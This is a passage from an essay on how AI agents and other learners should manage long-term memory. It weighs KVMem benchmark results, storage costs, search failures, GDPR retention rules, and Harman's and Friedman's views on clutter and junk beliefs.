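On LongMemEval-S, KVMem took about half a second to start answering, compared with 27 seconds for the summary and search. The archive makes a very large difference on these tests because the questions are about details of the history itself, so the results don't necessarily contradict Belcak and colleagues. When Chai and colleagues gave an agent complete software tasks, KVMem raised the agent's success rate only from 43.8% to 48.4%. An agent can usually finish a job using its files and a good summary, but answering questions about what happened along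 the way often requires the original record.

### What a complete record costs

A million tokens take up about 4 megabytes as text, but about 275 gigabytes as a KV cache in the model that Kim and colleagues measured (275 kilobytes per token). When KVMem's storage is full, the current version compacts the oldest history into text, so an agent that runs for long enough still has to choose what to lose.

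A search can also fail when the record is intact. A keyword search for "overheating" won't find an engineer's remark that a unit "felt hot". A search by meaning probably would, but someone still has to think to search. An agent that has lost the instruction not to delete emails has no reason to look for it. Salle and colleagues saved each agent's full history in a file and gave its location in the summary. On the research papers, having this file didn't improve the results of the two newer models, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

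Old material can mislead a learner that searches the archive. If a project's deadline has changed three times, the archive contains four deadlines, and the oldest may best match the wording of the question. Deleting the first three would prevent the mistake, but it would also remove evidence needed if someone later disputes when the deadline changed. Marking them as outdated avoids both problems, as long as someone notices each change.

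Irrelevant material also causes problems. In a second set of experiments, Belcak and colleagues let agents read long documents piece by piece instead of all at once, and accuracy rose by as much as 40 points. Some documents were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, which may explain part of the largest gains.

The law may forbid a complete record as well. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to specify why they are collecting personal data. In general, they may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. If a company records the pump meeting to write the minutes, it must normally delete the recording once the minutes are final, or remove whatever identifies the speakers. Keeping the recording in case it is useful one day is unlikely to count as a purpose. The regulation allows longer storage for research,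 statistics and archives in the public interest, with safeguards.

An anonymous transcript could still contain the remark about the hot unit, but the manager would not know whom to ask. The rule makes organisations set a criterion in advance for a good reason, which is that the organisation benefits from being able to consult the recording later, while the people recorded bear much of the risk if it leaks.

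### Clutter and changing interests

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gives a reason to forget things even when storage is legal and cheap. His principle of *clutter avoidance*, from *Change in View* (1986), is that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. Someone who believes that a pump is hot could validly infer that the pump is hot or the moon is made of cheese, and could keep adding such conclusions indefinitely. These would take up time and memory and make important things harder to recall.

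Harman applies the same idea to evidence. People seldom remember why they came to believe something, and he thinks they can reasonably keep the belief until they find a positive reason to doubt its basis. This is close to royf's advice to update and then forget, and has the same drawback when a new explanation turns up.

Jane Friedman draws a stronger conclusion in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology* (2018). She argues that if people should avoid junk beliefs, good evidence for a claim is not always enough to justify believing it, and what someone should believe depends partly on what interests them.

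Friedman's view is difficult to apply to memory because interests change. Nobody at the meeting was interested in the hot test unit, but a month later the manager cared about little else. Someone who holds this view could reply that the company always had an interest in whether its pumps were safe, and that the people at the meeting failed to see the connection. That is a fair reply about the engineer's remark, but it is less convincing for the name of a component's supplier, which may have served no interest anyone had at the time.

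Harman's principle is also about minds, and a person can leave trivial details in a notebook. The principle therefore supports the arrangement that worked best in the experiments, which kept a small memory in view and a larger record elsewhere. But his concern about recall applies to the notebook too, because each extra page makes the others harder to find.

### Whether an index brings back the early choice

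A learner with an archive must still decide what to keep in view. Lin and colleagues derive a rule that compares the penalty for keeping an item in view with the expected loss if it is only in the archive. Ignoring the effort of searching, that loss is the chance of needing the item, times the chance that the learner fails to retrieve it, times the damage if that happens. Suppose the damage is 100 and the penalty for keeping an item in view is 1. For an instruction not to delete emails, there might be a 30% chance that the agent will need it and a 90% chance that the agent won't think to look for it, so the expected loss is 27. For a supplier's name, the chances might be 1% and 20%, so the expected loss is 0.2. The instruction therefore belongs in the summary, where the agent will see it, and the name can stay in the archive. These estimates have to be made in advance, like any other ranking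 of importance, but if the one for the supplier is wrong, the agent can still search the archive for the name.

An agent can also keep a note of where information is stored. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, an archive has four addresses that each hold a random bit, and the agent will need one of those bits. If the agent has time to read only one address, a two-bit note of the right address reduces its error rate from 37.5% to zero. But the note contains no information about the bit itself, so a learner that ranked its notes by the usual measure of information about the answer would delete it.

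Someone has to choose what such notes and indexes describe, usually before the questions arrive. KVMem represents each block of 32 tokens by an average of their keys, which it calculates as the model reads. In a simple version of the scoring, comparing a query with this average gives the average of the 32 tokens' separate scores. If one token scores 16 and the rest score 0, the block scores 0.5. A block whose tokens all score 1 ranks higher, although none of them matches the query well. Such an index could therefore miss an isolated remark in a passage about something else.

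The company therefore still has to choose in advance what to index, but a bad index is easier to correct than a deletion. After the first pumps fail, it can search its old recordings again for any mention of heat, touch or smell, and build a new index if the old one doesn't cover them. It needs time to do this and a reason to suspect the first search missed something.

An index cannot supply information that the learner never recorded. A sound recording of the meeting would contain the engineer's remark but not the temperature of the test unit, which nobody measured.
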